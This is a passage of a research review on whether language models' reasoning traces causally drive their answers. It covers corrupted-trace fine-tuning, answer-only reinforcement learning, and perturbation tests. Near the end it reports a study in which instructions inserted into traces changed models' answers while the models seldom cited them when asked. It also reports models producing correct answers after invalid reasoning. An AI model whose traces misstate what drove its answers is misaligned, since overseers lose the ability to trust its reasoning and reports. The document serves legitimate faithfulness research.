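The experiments with whole steps are more relevant here because they left the final part of each solution intact, including an extensive step-by-step explanation and the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced every step in the trace with steps from other problems, accuracy fell to 44.5%, well below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Accuracy was 49.5% when they deleted every step and 56.1% when they put the steps in random order.

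Replacing all the steps is similar to swapping traces, and deleting them all is similar to training without traces, so the results follow the same order as in iGSM: correct traces do best, no traces do worse, and irrelevant traces do worst. The comparison is imperfect because the replaced steps came from many different problems and the intact explanation contained correct reasoning of its own. Li and colleagues found that models trained on replaced steps would mention a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", and that more than 92% of outputs from models trained on reordered steps began with a word such as "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. These models evidently learned to write incoherent traces, which made their answers less accurate.

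### When the training answers are wrong too

Li and colleagues also trained the model on solutions with wrong final answers, and it scored 63.1%, only 3.2 points lower than when trained on correct solutions. Chandra and colleagues studied this case in more detail with smaller models. Many of their wrong solutions were mostly sound. When they read ten by hand, six had only minor problems.

To test the effect of removing sound steps, they had a model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on each mixture. It solved 23% of the MATH500 competition problems when none of the training solutions were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. The model had solved 12% before fine-tuning,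 so training only on flawed solutions probably made it worse. This suggests that the ordinary wrong solutions helped because of their correct steps.

Chandra and colleagues checked some of the solutions used for training, but, as in the digit experiment, they scored the trained models only on final answers. The results therefore don't show whether a model that learned from flawed solutions wrote flawed traces before its correct answers.

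## Invalid traces after correct training and after reinforcement learning

Models trained only on correct traces also write invalid ones, so some of the invalid traces in the earlier experiments might have appeared without any corruption. These models rarely write invalid traces on familiar problems but often do on harder ones. Their invalid traces also differ from swapped traces, because a model that makes an error in its trace usually gets the answer wrong too.

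### Maze models trained on correct searches

When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their small network on 500,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces, 97.7% of its correct paths through new Wilson mazes followed a log that passed the validator's replay. (Another table in the same paper gives 97.1%.)

The paper also tested a different model from the one that scored 97.7%, trained on 50,000 mazes of controlled length. On familiar lengths, 87.9% of this model's correct paths followed a valid log, but on the longest problems in the paper only 51.8% did. Longer problems therefore lowered validity by 36 points.

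The next table gives the share of correct paths that followed a valid log for two other models trained on correct traces.

| Test mazes | Small network, trained on Searchformer-style mazes | Pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Wilson mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 89.0% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| DFS | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Drunkard | 85.2% | 33.7% |
| Searchformer-style | 81.1% | 6.6% |

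The pretrained model never reached a correct path after an invalid log on mazes without loops, but two thirds of its correct paths on the Drunkard caves followed invalid logs. The unfamiliarity of the caves could explain this difference, although the small network produced valid logs least often on the maze type it was trained on. Loops may also matter, since a maze with several routes has more correct paths for a model to give after a faulty search.

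A repeat run of the small network lists a validity of 42.6% for Wilson mazes, compared with 89.0% in the first run, probably because the denominator changed. In every column of the repeat run, validity is slightly below accuracy (42.6% and 43.3% for Wilson, 62.3% and 66.3% for Drunkard), as one would expect if it were a share of all outputs rather than of correct answers. Dividing validity by accuracy gives 91% to 98%, somewhat higher than in the first run.

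### Legal searches followed by a different path

Most invalid logs from these models can't be parsed, and most of the rest break a rule of the search. In a "trace–plan mismatch", the search obeys all the rules and reaches the goal, but the model then writes a path that the search didn't find. Valmeekam and colleagues count this as the first error in 8.2% of outputs from the Wilson-trained network and 6.7% from the Searchformer-style one. They describe it as a lack of faithfulness between trace and answer.

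Those percentages cover all outputs, right and wrong, apparently pooled over the five types of test maze. Mismatches are more common among searches that obeyed the rules. The path departed from the search in 16% of these cases for the first network and 14% for the second.

A mismatch is better evidence of decoupling than a faulty search, because the answer differs from what the trace found. But it could also be a copying slip in a path of many cells. In a maze without loops, the search finds the only direct route, so a different path will almost always be wrong. If the maze has loops, a different path might be a second legal route, which would suggest that the network had another source for its answer. Counting right and wrong mismatched answers separately for each kind of maze would show whether copying slips or answers from another source are more common.

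Valmeekam and colleagues' results for the Searchformer-style network are evidence against their conclusion that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct answer. Averaged over the five test sets, 44.7% of the network's outputs had a correct path, 39.7% had a valid trace and 38.7% had both. About 97% of outputs with a valid trace therefore had a correct path, compared with about 10% of those with an invalid trace.

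Some of that gap comes from the definition of validity, since the validator rejects any log that doesn't match the path. If mismatched logs are counted as legal searches to remove this problem, the path was correct after at least 83% of legal searches and at most 11% of the others. Many of the others couldn't be parsed, and some of those may have ended before producing a path. Excluding the logs that couldn't be parsed raises the 11% to at most 27%, still far below 83%. This is evidence that the correctness of the path and the legality of the search are statistically dependent, but not that one causes the other.

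### Longer problems in school mathematics

The iGSM arithmetic problems give a clearer picture, because their checker judges the trace without looking at the answer. When Puduppully and colleagues tested their correct-trace model at 15 operations (op 15), the longest problems in training, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At op 23 this had risen to 31.6%. The full counts for the 4,096 problems at op 23 are:

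| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

After a valid trace the answer was correct 1,626 times out of 1,735, or 94%. After an invalid trace it was correct 750 times out of 2,361, or 32%. The correlation between validity and correctness is

$$\varphi = \frac{1626 \times 1611 - 109 \times 750}{\sqrt{1735 \times 2361 \times 2376 \times 1720}} \approx 0.62.$$

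The same calculation for the other lengths shows what changes as problems get longer.

| Op | Invalid traces | Accuracy after valid | Accuracy after invalid | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49 | 99.5% | 40.8% | 0.5% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 810 | 96.0% | 31.6% | 7.5% | 0.69 |
| 21 | 1,193 | 96.0% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| 22 | 1,774 | 93.9% | 33.5% | 21.4% | 0.64 |
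| 23 | 2,361 | 93.7% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 0.62 |

From op 20 to op 23, accuracy after an invalid trace stays at about a third. The share of correct answers that have invalid traces quadruples, mainly because the model writes nearly three times as many invalid traces and fewer correct answers overall. The statistical dependence between trace validity and answer correctness weakens only slightly. Puduppully and colleagues describe answers and traces as decoupling on harder problems, which is right in the sense that correct answers appear with invalid traces more often.

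The pattern is fairly stable across training runs. The first run scored 58.0% at op 23, the second scored 47.3%, and a third, trained for twice as long, scored 58.5%. In all three, 68% to 71% of the correct answers had a valid trace.

A correlation of 0.62 is much higher than the values of about 0.02 and 0.06 implied by Bhambri and colleagues' chi-squared tests on question answering. Those models had trained on wrong traces, but the tasks also differ. In an arithmetic problem, each step supplies a number for a later one, so an early error tends to make the later steps wrong too. In the question-answering data, the answer doesn't depend on the question type stated in the trace, and the fact the trace quotes is already in the passage. Near-zero correlations in one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other.

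### How right answers survive wrong steps

The 750 correct answers with invalid traces at op 23 need a closer look, because many of the errors couldn't have changed the answer.

| Error in the trace | Number at op 23 |
|---|---|
| The trace does not parse | 352 |
| Wrong input, but with the same value as the right one | 234 |
| Wrong value, which a later step multiplies by zero | 119 |
| Wrong value reaches the last step, but the answer matches | 20 |
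| Wrong value that no later step uses | 4 |
| Undefined, misordered or redefined name | 14 |
| Name that is not in the problem | 6 |
| Other | 1 |

In one of the printed examples, each stork has 7 more thalami than an owl has organs. The model instead added 7 to the number of cells in an owl, but still got the correct result of 7 because both numbers were 0. In another, it had to multiply the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the number of cells in each valve, but used the number of cells in a different organ. The product was still 0 because the cheetah had no mitral valves.

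The arithmetic in both traces is correct, and following the numbers leads to the model's answer. The checker found no arithmetic errors among these 750 traces. The same-value and zero cases make up 353 of them, or 47%. These traces are invalid as derivations, but their answers still follow from the numbers written, so they aren't evidence that the model's answers are decoupled from its traces.

In a rarer case, the model's error cancelled out. It calculated the number of animals in one park as 15 instead of 6. Another park had 5 more zebra paddocks than that number, and the question depended on the difference between the two, which was 5 regardless of the first value.

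Selection explains why harmless errors are so common in this group. If a model follows its trace, an error that changes a needed value will usually produce a wrong answer, and the output is then counted among the 1,611 in the other column. That leaves the outputs where the error did not affect the answer. Harmless errors are also more likely because iGSM problems contain many zeros.

The 352 traces that don't parse are harder to interpret. In the printed example, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a small u, and every quantity in the problem was 0. If most of the traces contain similar slips, they belong with the harmless errors. Puduppully and colleagues don't classify these traces further, so nearly half of the cases at op 23 remain unclassified.

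### Valid steps that the answer does not need

Valid traces can also contain steps that the answer doesn't need. In the iGSM training problems, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain. Puduppully and colleagues took 20-operation problems and changed only the question, so that it asked for a randomly chosen quantity. Among correctly answered problems, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the chain for the original question, which suggests that the model had partly learned to work towards the end of the chain whatever the question was.

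They also trained models on correct traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At op 15, only 40% of these models' traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. Their accuracy was lower at op 15 (86.5% and 90.1% in two runs, against 98.8% and 99.1%) but higher at op 23 (68.7% and 67.0%, against 58.0% and 47.3%). The models may have done better at op 23 because the longer training traces gave them practice with longer calculations.

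A step can be correct but unnecessary, and changing such a step shouldn't affect the answer. So even a valid trace may be only partly relevant to the answer that follows it.

### Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer

All the models so far learned by imitating recorded traces. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own traces and earns a reward for correct answers. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the program samples a group of outputs and gives output $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It then computes an "advantage",

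$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Valmeekam and colleagues used groups of 16 outputs. If 4 of the 16 paths are correct, the mean reward $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The trace tokens get the same advantage as the answer tokens, whether or not the trace is valid.

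The next table shows the effect on five maze models. The first row covers Searchformer-style test mazes, and the other rows cover Wilson mazes. The three partly swapped models trained on 50,000 mazes and the other two on 500,000. The last column is the product of the two before it, expressed as a share of all outputs.

| Training traces | Accuracy | Correct answers with a valid trace | Outputs with both |
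|---|---|---|---|
| All correct (Searchformer-style) | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 45.6% → 38.7% |
| One quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 54.9% → 75.8% |
| Half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50.2% → 64.7% |
| Three quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18.2% → 12.0% |
| All swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose in every row, while validity went in both directions. The all-swapped model ended up solving nearly every Wilson maze without writing a single valid trace before a correct answer. In the first row, the whole gain in accuracy came with invalid traces: correct answers after invalid traces rose from 10.6% to 50.4% of outputs. (The swapped model trained on the same mazes had already scored 89.1% before any reinforcement learning.)

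Valmeekam and colleagues report that GRPO lowered trace validity in most of the partly swapped models. In the half-swapped model, a smaller share of correct answers had valid traces after GRPO. But the model gave so many more correct answers that the share of all outputs with both a correct answer and a valid trace rose by 14.5 points. In the quarter-swapped model, validity rose by both measures. In the Wilson-trained model with correct traces, the share of all outputs with a valid trace rose from 42.6% to 47.8% across the five maze types.

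### Whether answer rewards should favour valid traces

There is a theoretical argument that rewarding answers should improve traces as well. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suppose that a correct trace leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and an incorrect trace with a lower probability $\beta$. If the model writes a correct trace with probability $p$, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are then

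$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for correct and incorrect traces. The first is positive and the second negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes correct traces steadily more common.

This doesn't apply to the swapped model, because $p$ is zero or very close to it. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes, and the swapped model rarely or never writes a valid trace.

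The Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces is a more serious test. It easily meets the main assumption, since its paths were correct after about 97% of valid traces and 10% of invalid ones. But the share of outputs with a valid trace across the test mazes rose only from 39.7% to 41.8% by the midpoint of GRPO, then fell to 32.8%.

The theorem compares average advantages, but GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, so it doesn't reward a correct answer more for having a valid trace. If training only reweighted the outputs that a model already gives for each maze, correct answers with valid and invalid traces would become more likely by the same factor. Outputs with both a valid trace and a correct answer could not become rarer, but they fell from 45.6% to 38.7%. Training must also have changed how the network writes its traces, probably because a change to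 the network that makes one output more likely affects many others.

Unparseable logs fell from 31.1% to 21.7% of outputs, while logs in which the search explored a cell it had never opened rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have learned to leave out unneeded entries, which would break the rules of the search but could leave the route readable in the log. In that case, the answers might still depend on the traces. Alternatively, the model may have drifted towards searches unrelated to the maze. Checking whether the final path appears in the invalid logs would help distinguish these explanations.

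### Language models after answer-only training

The evidence is weaker for ordinary language models, because researchers usually need another model to judge the trace. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge and found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with answer rewards produced a correct trace together with a correct answer more often than its base model did.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, applied GRPO to a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On problems that only the trained model solved, they rated about 85% of its traces free of errors, compared with 0% for the original model. The 0% was guaranteed, because they counted every trace with a wrong answer as incoherent and the original model got all these problems wrong. Their judge, GPT-4o, classified only 57.8% of a set of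 human-labelled traces correctly. The paper sensibly presents its measure as one of local coherence, not validity.

Rewarding the steps directly is an alternative. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares the two approaches on small models and reports its highest trace validity, 60%, for a reward based 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer. That figure comes from only 45 questions, so its standard error is about 7 points.

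Whether the answers depend on the traces after such training is a separate question from whether the traces are valid. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards based on its final answers. They scored each trace by cutting it short at successive points and measuring how much the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability after the full trace. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give that answer without the rest of the trace.

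This score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second score, which measured whether another model could get the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together, fell on 17 tasks. Where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained with traces, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, the model trained with traces led by about 18 points. Yu and colleagues did not check whether the steps were valid, but their results suggest that training on answers can produce a model that hardly needs its traces.

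The traces a model writes before reinforcement learning seem to matter a great deal. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations from a stronger model, without the answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the first score ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar contrast. One model stopped writing any reasoning partway through reinforcement learning and still received rewards for correct formatting, while a model first fine-tuned on traces kept writing coherent ones.

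## Testing dependence by changing the trace

Most of the results so far come from unaltered outputs, so they can't show whether a model would have answered differently after a different trace. Testing that requires changing the trace while keeping the question the same, as Yu and colleagues did when they cut traces short. Most of the tests in use come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an earlier paper by Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023).

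### Five changes to a trace

The table shows each change applied to a short trace for the jar problem: "Jars at first = 3 × 8 = 24. Jars left = 24 − 4 = 20."

| Change | What the model sees before it goes on | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Jars at first = 3 × 8 = 24. | Whether the answer was settled before the trace ended |
| Mistake inserted | Jars at first = 3 × 8 = 26. | Whether an error carries through to the answer |
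| Filler | … … … … | Whether extra tokens help without any content |
| Paraphrase | To begin with there are 3 × 8 = 24 jars. | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Another problem's trace | Buses = 2. Seats per bus = 30. | Whether the content has to fit the question |

The first four are from Lanham and colleagues. The last is the obvious addition for a model trained on swapped traces.

In tests that add a mistake to the trace or paraphrase part of it, the model writes the rest of the trace itself and then answers. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each trace because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a model could copy it. Any edit to an early step has the same problem if the later steps are left in place.

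One example asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model's own trace gave 7.2%, which was one of the five options. When the experimenters changed the 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The answer changed with the trace, so the model had not ignored the trace.

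### Counting changed answers

A simple score is the share of answers that change when the trace changes and the question does not. Write $a(x, t)$ for the model's answer after question $x$ and trace $t$, and $t'$ for the changed trace. For $N$ questions, the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x_i, t'_i) \neq a(x_i, t_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. If $F$ is zero, the answers are causally independent of the trace for that kind of change. For most of the changes, a higher $F$ means more dependence on the trace. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so there a high $F$ would suggest that the model relies on something other than what the words say.

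A model that samples tokens at random can give different answers from the same trace, so the experimenter should also rerun it with the trace unchanged to get a baseline for $F$. If 10% of answers change in those reruns, an $F$ of 12% after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit affected the answers.

It also helps to record which answer the model switches to. Suppose the edited jar trace reads "Jars per shelf = 6" and continues to 18 and then 14. A model that follows its trace will answer 14. If it answers 37, the edit has probably disrupted it. Both answers count as changes in $F$, but only 14 shows that the model used the content of the trace.

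### Large differences between tasks

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampling 100 traces per question. The traces averaged about four sentences. For the cutting test, they plotted the share of unchanged answers against the share of the trace given to the model, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. They scored the test with inserted mistakes in the same way.

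| Task | Score, trace cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Compared with answering without a trace, using the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. The same model can therefore depend heavily on its traces for one task and hardly at all for another.

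On LogiQA, the answers depended on the traces even though the traces barely improved accuracy, a possibility raised earlier. On HellaSwag, the traces lowered accuracy and still affected the answers.

Dependence also fell as models improved. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often with easier sums and with larger models. A model that can already answer directly needs the trace less. This matters for the fine-tuned maze and mathematics models because many of them could solve their problems without a trace.

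### Removing a trace and contradicting it

Removing a trace can give very different results from replacing it with a wrong one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared the two on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the trace with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer.

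They also tested whether the model's internal values could predict its answer before the trace began. They averaged those values at the last token of the prompt, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions. The last column gives the probability that this method ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", so guessing would score 0.5. All figures are averages over the five models.

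| Task | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, trace contradicted | Prediction before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% | 68% | 0.996 |
| Social norms | 1% | 18% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 24% | 36% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 32% | 0.748 |

On the anachronism questions, the models nearly always gave the same answer without the trace, and the answer could be read from the network before they generated any text. Yet a misleading trace changed the answer two times out of three. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models form an answer in advance but abandon it when the text they are given contradicts it. A test that only removed the trace would have suggested that these answers were independent of it, while one that only contradicted the trace would have suggested strong dependence.

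"Removing the trace" can mean different things. On logical deduction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.2% with traces and 72.4% without, so removing the trace should have made at least 13% of its correct answers wrong. But in the ellipsis test, none of the 50 answers changed. The likely reason is that the prompt in the ellipsis test still contained four worked examples with traces, while the prompt in the accuracy test did not.

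The model may not use an answer that researchers can read from its network early on. To check this, Cox and colleagues added the difference between "yes" and "no" to the network's internal values at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. However, because they added it throughout the output, it could alter the trace as well as the answer. In one output, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then answered accordingly.

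A language model judged 200 traces from runs where the answer became wrong. In 47, the conclusion followed from a false statement. In 40, the statements were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Another 108 had both faults, and the other five were rated as sound. The 40 traces with true statements are the best sign that a model can reach its answer without using what it wrote. On GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to write long traces, the early predictions were weaker on three of the four tasks and the intervention had almost no effect. Findings from ordinary chat models may therefore not carry over to reasoning models.

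### Errors that a model repairs

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace, because the model may have noticed and corrected the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied such cases by starting a model's trace with a simple arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and letting the model continue. They used Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

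The next table gives the share of outputs in which the trace reached a wrong result but the final answer was right.

| Model | Error inserted | Error inserted, question hidden | No error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 0.5% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 0.5% |

The middle column shows a control condition in which the question was hidden, so the model couldn't discard the faulty trace and solve the problem again from the question. The recovery rate fell only moderately. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect and correct the error rather than ignoring the trace.

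Hiding the question is a weaker control than it looks, because the trace still contains most of the question. In the example, a woman collects 16 eggs, uses 3 and 4 of them, and sells the rest for $2 each. The faulty trace gives all four numbers, so a model can add 3 and 4 correctly and reach $18 without the question. This shows that the model can repair the answer from the trace, but not that it does so when the question is visible. The model may also have memorized the answer, since the eggs problem is public. Models also recovered the correct answer on newly written problems, at rates of 49% to 72%, but the question was visible in those runs. Hiding the question on the new problems would address both concerns.

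The correction is also visible in the printed examples. After the faulty trace ends, the model writes out 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18 before giving its answer. Under this report's definition, these lines are part of the trace because they come between the question and the scored answer. A stricter test would require the model to give only a number immediately after the faulty trace.

Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to repair. When the models made their own mistakes, only 5% to 11% of the traces with a wrong result led to a correct answer. Part of the difference from inserted errors arises because models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard. But a capable model would rarely write 3 + 4 = 6, so inserting such an error tests how the model handles strange input as much as how it normally uses its traces.

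A better edit would avoid the internal contradiction. If the jar trace gives 6 jars per shelf and calculates correctly from there, the model can detect the error only by comparing the trace with the question. An answer of 14 would then show that the model followed the trace, and an answer of 20 would show that it worked from the question instead.

### Instructions placed in a trace

Inserted text has a much stronger effect when the question has no correct answer for the model to return to. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions whose answers almost always included one particular item, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They then began the trace with a sentence saying that the model should avoid that item,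 and gave either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, absurd reason | Item listed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The experiment used 100 outputs per question in each condition, 45,000 in all, which leaves no doubt that the content of a trace can change these models' answers. But it tests whether a model follows an instruction in its trace, which is different from using the intermediate results of a calculation. A model could do one without the other.

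When asked why they had left the item out, the models cited the absurd reason in only 1% to 18% of cases. Asking a model whether it used its trace therefore can't replace changing the trace as a test of dependence.

### Disagreement between the tests

If all these tests measured a single property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues checked this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They sampled several traces for each question, scored them with one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests, and trained the model towards the higher-scoring traces. They measured how much the probability of the original answer fell after the edit, instead of counting changed answers.

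The scores on the other three tests rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on a science dataset and in 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Chance would give about 36, so the tests have something in common, but not enough for one to replace another. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues point out that a model scores well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer the same, but on the other tests by changing it. A model that learns to change its answer after every edit will also change it when the edit is harmless.

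Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on traces with inserted mistakes roughly doubled its score on that test for the science questions, from 0.097 to 0.191. Its score for traces cut short hardly changed (0.121 before, 0.119 after).

### Tests on models trained with altered traces

None of the three main studies of corrupted traces, on mazes, question answering and iGSM, reports a test of this kind in its main text. Puduppully and colleagues say that working out how a model reasons requires counterfactual tests, which check what would happen if something were different. In these studies, the idea that the models ignore their corrupted traces is inferred from accuracy, not measured.

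Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) combined fine-tuning with such tests in an early related study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions, using training examples that had answers but no traces, except in mathematics. They then cut off the models' own traces after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and measured the fraction of answers that stayed the same, which is $1 - F$. They also ran tests with filler and paraphrases.

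They report that fine-tuning lowered faithfulness on average across the four datasets, and that smaller models were affected more when the training data required little reasoning. This would be expected if practice at answering directly from the question makes answers depend less on the trace. Training on swapped traces gives a model the same kind of practice. However, the fine-tuned Llama models also wrote worse traces. Cutting a poor trace short removes less useful information, so the answer might stay the same even if the model used its traces as much as before.

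A method closer to corrupted-trace training gave the opposite result. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaced one step in a model's trace with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and fine-tuned it on the continuation. *LIFT* kept only cases where the replacement made the original answer less likely, and added the correct answer to the cases where the replacement had the largest effect. Some training examples therefore paired a damaged trace with a correct answer.

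They tested each trained model by replacing steps in the same way and measuring how much the log-probability of its original answer fell. A fall of $s$ means the answer became $e^s$ times less likely. They appear to have fine-tuned the comparison model on answers alone.

| Model | GSM8K, comparison | GSM8K, LIFT | StrategyQA, comparison | StrategyQA, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 | 1.71 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
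| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a step made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely in the comparison model and 3.8 times less likely after LIFT. Dependence also rose when they cut traces short, so the result isn't specific to the edit used in training. If fine-tuning on answers alone reduces dependence, as Lobo and colleagues found, part of the gap could come from the comparison model. (The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, which is well outside the stated error margins.)

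Swaroop and colleagues trained the model to predict only the text after the irrelevant step, so it never learned to write such steps. They also selected continuations that the irrelevant step had disrupted. A model trained on fully swapped traces instead learns to write the irrelevant text and then give an answer unrelated to it. So damaged traces in the training data don't by themselves determine whether a model will depend on its traces.

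### An experiment for the swapped-trace maze model

The small maze network of Valmeekam and colleagues, trained on swapped traces, would be a good subject for the missing test, because it was far more accurate than the same network trained without traces. There are at least three possible explanations of what its traces do:

- The network ignores the trace and works out the path from the maze description alone.
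- It uses the trace tokens as room for computation, whatever they say.
- The trace contains information about the current maze in a form that the validator can't recognise, such as the choice or order of cells.

An experimenter would give the trained network the same maze five times, each time with different text before the path. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that unfamiliar input does not itself disrupt the network's answers.

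| Text before the path | Trace ignored | Room for computation | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | Same path | Same path | Same path |
| Its trace for another maze | Same path | Same path, mostly | Accuracy falls |
| A valid search of this maze | Same path | Same path, mostly | Accuracy falls |
| Filler of equal length | Same path | Same path if any token will do | Accuracy falls |
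| Nothing | Same path | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The trace from another maze is the most useful condition because it looks just like what the network normally writes. If the network uses the trace tokens only for extra computation, the swap should do little harm, because the current maze is still in its input and whatever it computes at those tokens still concerns that maze. But the swap would remove any information hidden in the original trace.

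In principle, removing the trace separates the other two explanations. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the network needs the extra positions. But the network was never trained to write a path straight after a maze description, so accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Replacing the trace with filler has the same problem. When Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with dots, accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, and they suggest that the model may not have seen such sequences in training. Real log entries in random order would be a better filler for the maze network, because at least the tokens are familiar. Cutting the network's own trace at several points would also help, since a gradual decline in accuracy is harder to blame on a single unfamiliar transition.

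The valid search might raise accuracy, which none of the three explanations predicts. That would mean the network can extract a route from a search, even though this ability would hardly have helped it during training.

Several details would decide whether the results meant anything:

- The experimenter must check that the traces differ. If the maze network writes nearly the same trace every time, as the swapped iGSM model did in its two printed examples, exchanging one for another changes nothing, and $F$ will be zero for an uninteresting reason. Sampling the traces at random would give more variety.
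- Borrowed traces should match the originals in length, since a longer trace gives more room for computation.
- Wilson mazes are the best choice for comparing paths. In the Drunkard caves, which have loops, the network could switch to another correct path, which would count as a change in $F$ but not as a loss of accuracy.
- Correct and incorrect answers need separate counts. A path that was already wrong may change after any small disturbance.

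With 1,000 mazes, a score of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even a weak dependence would be visible.

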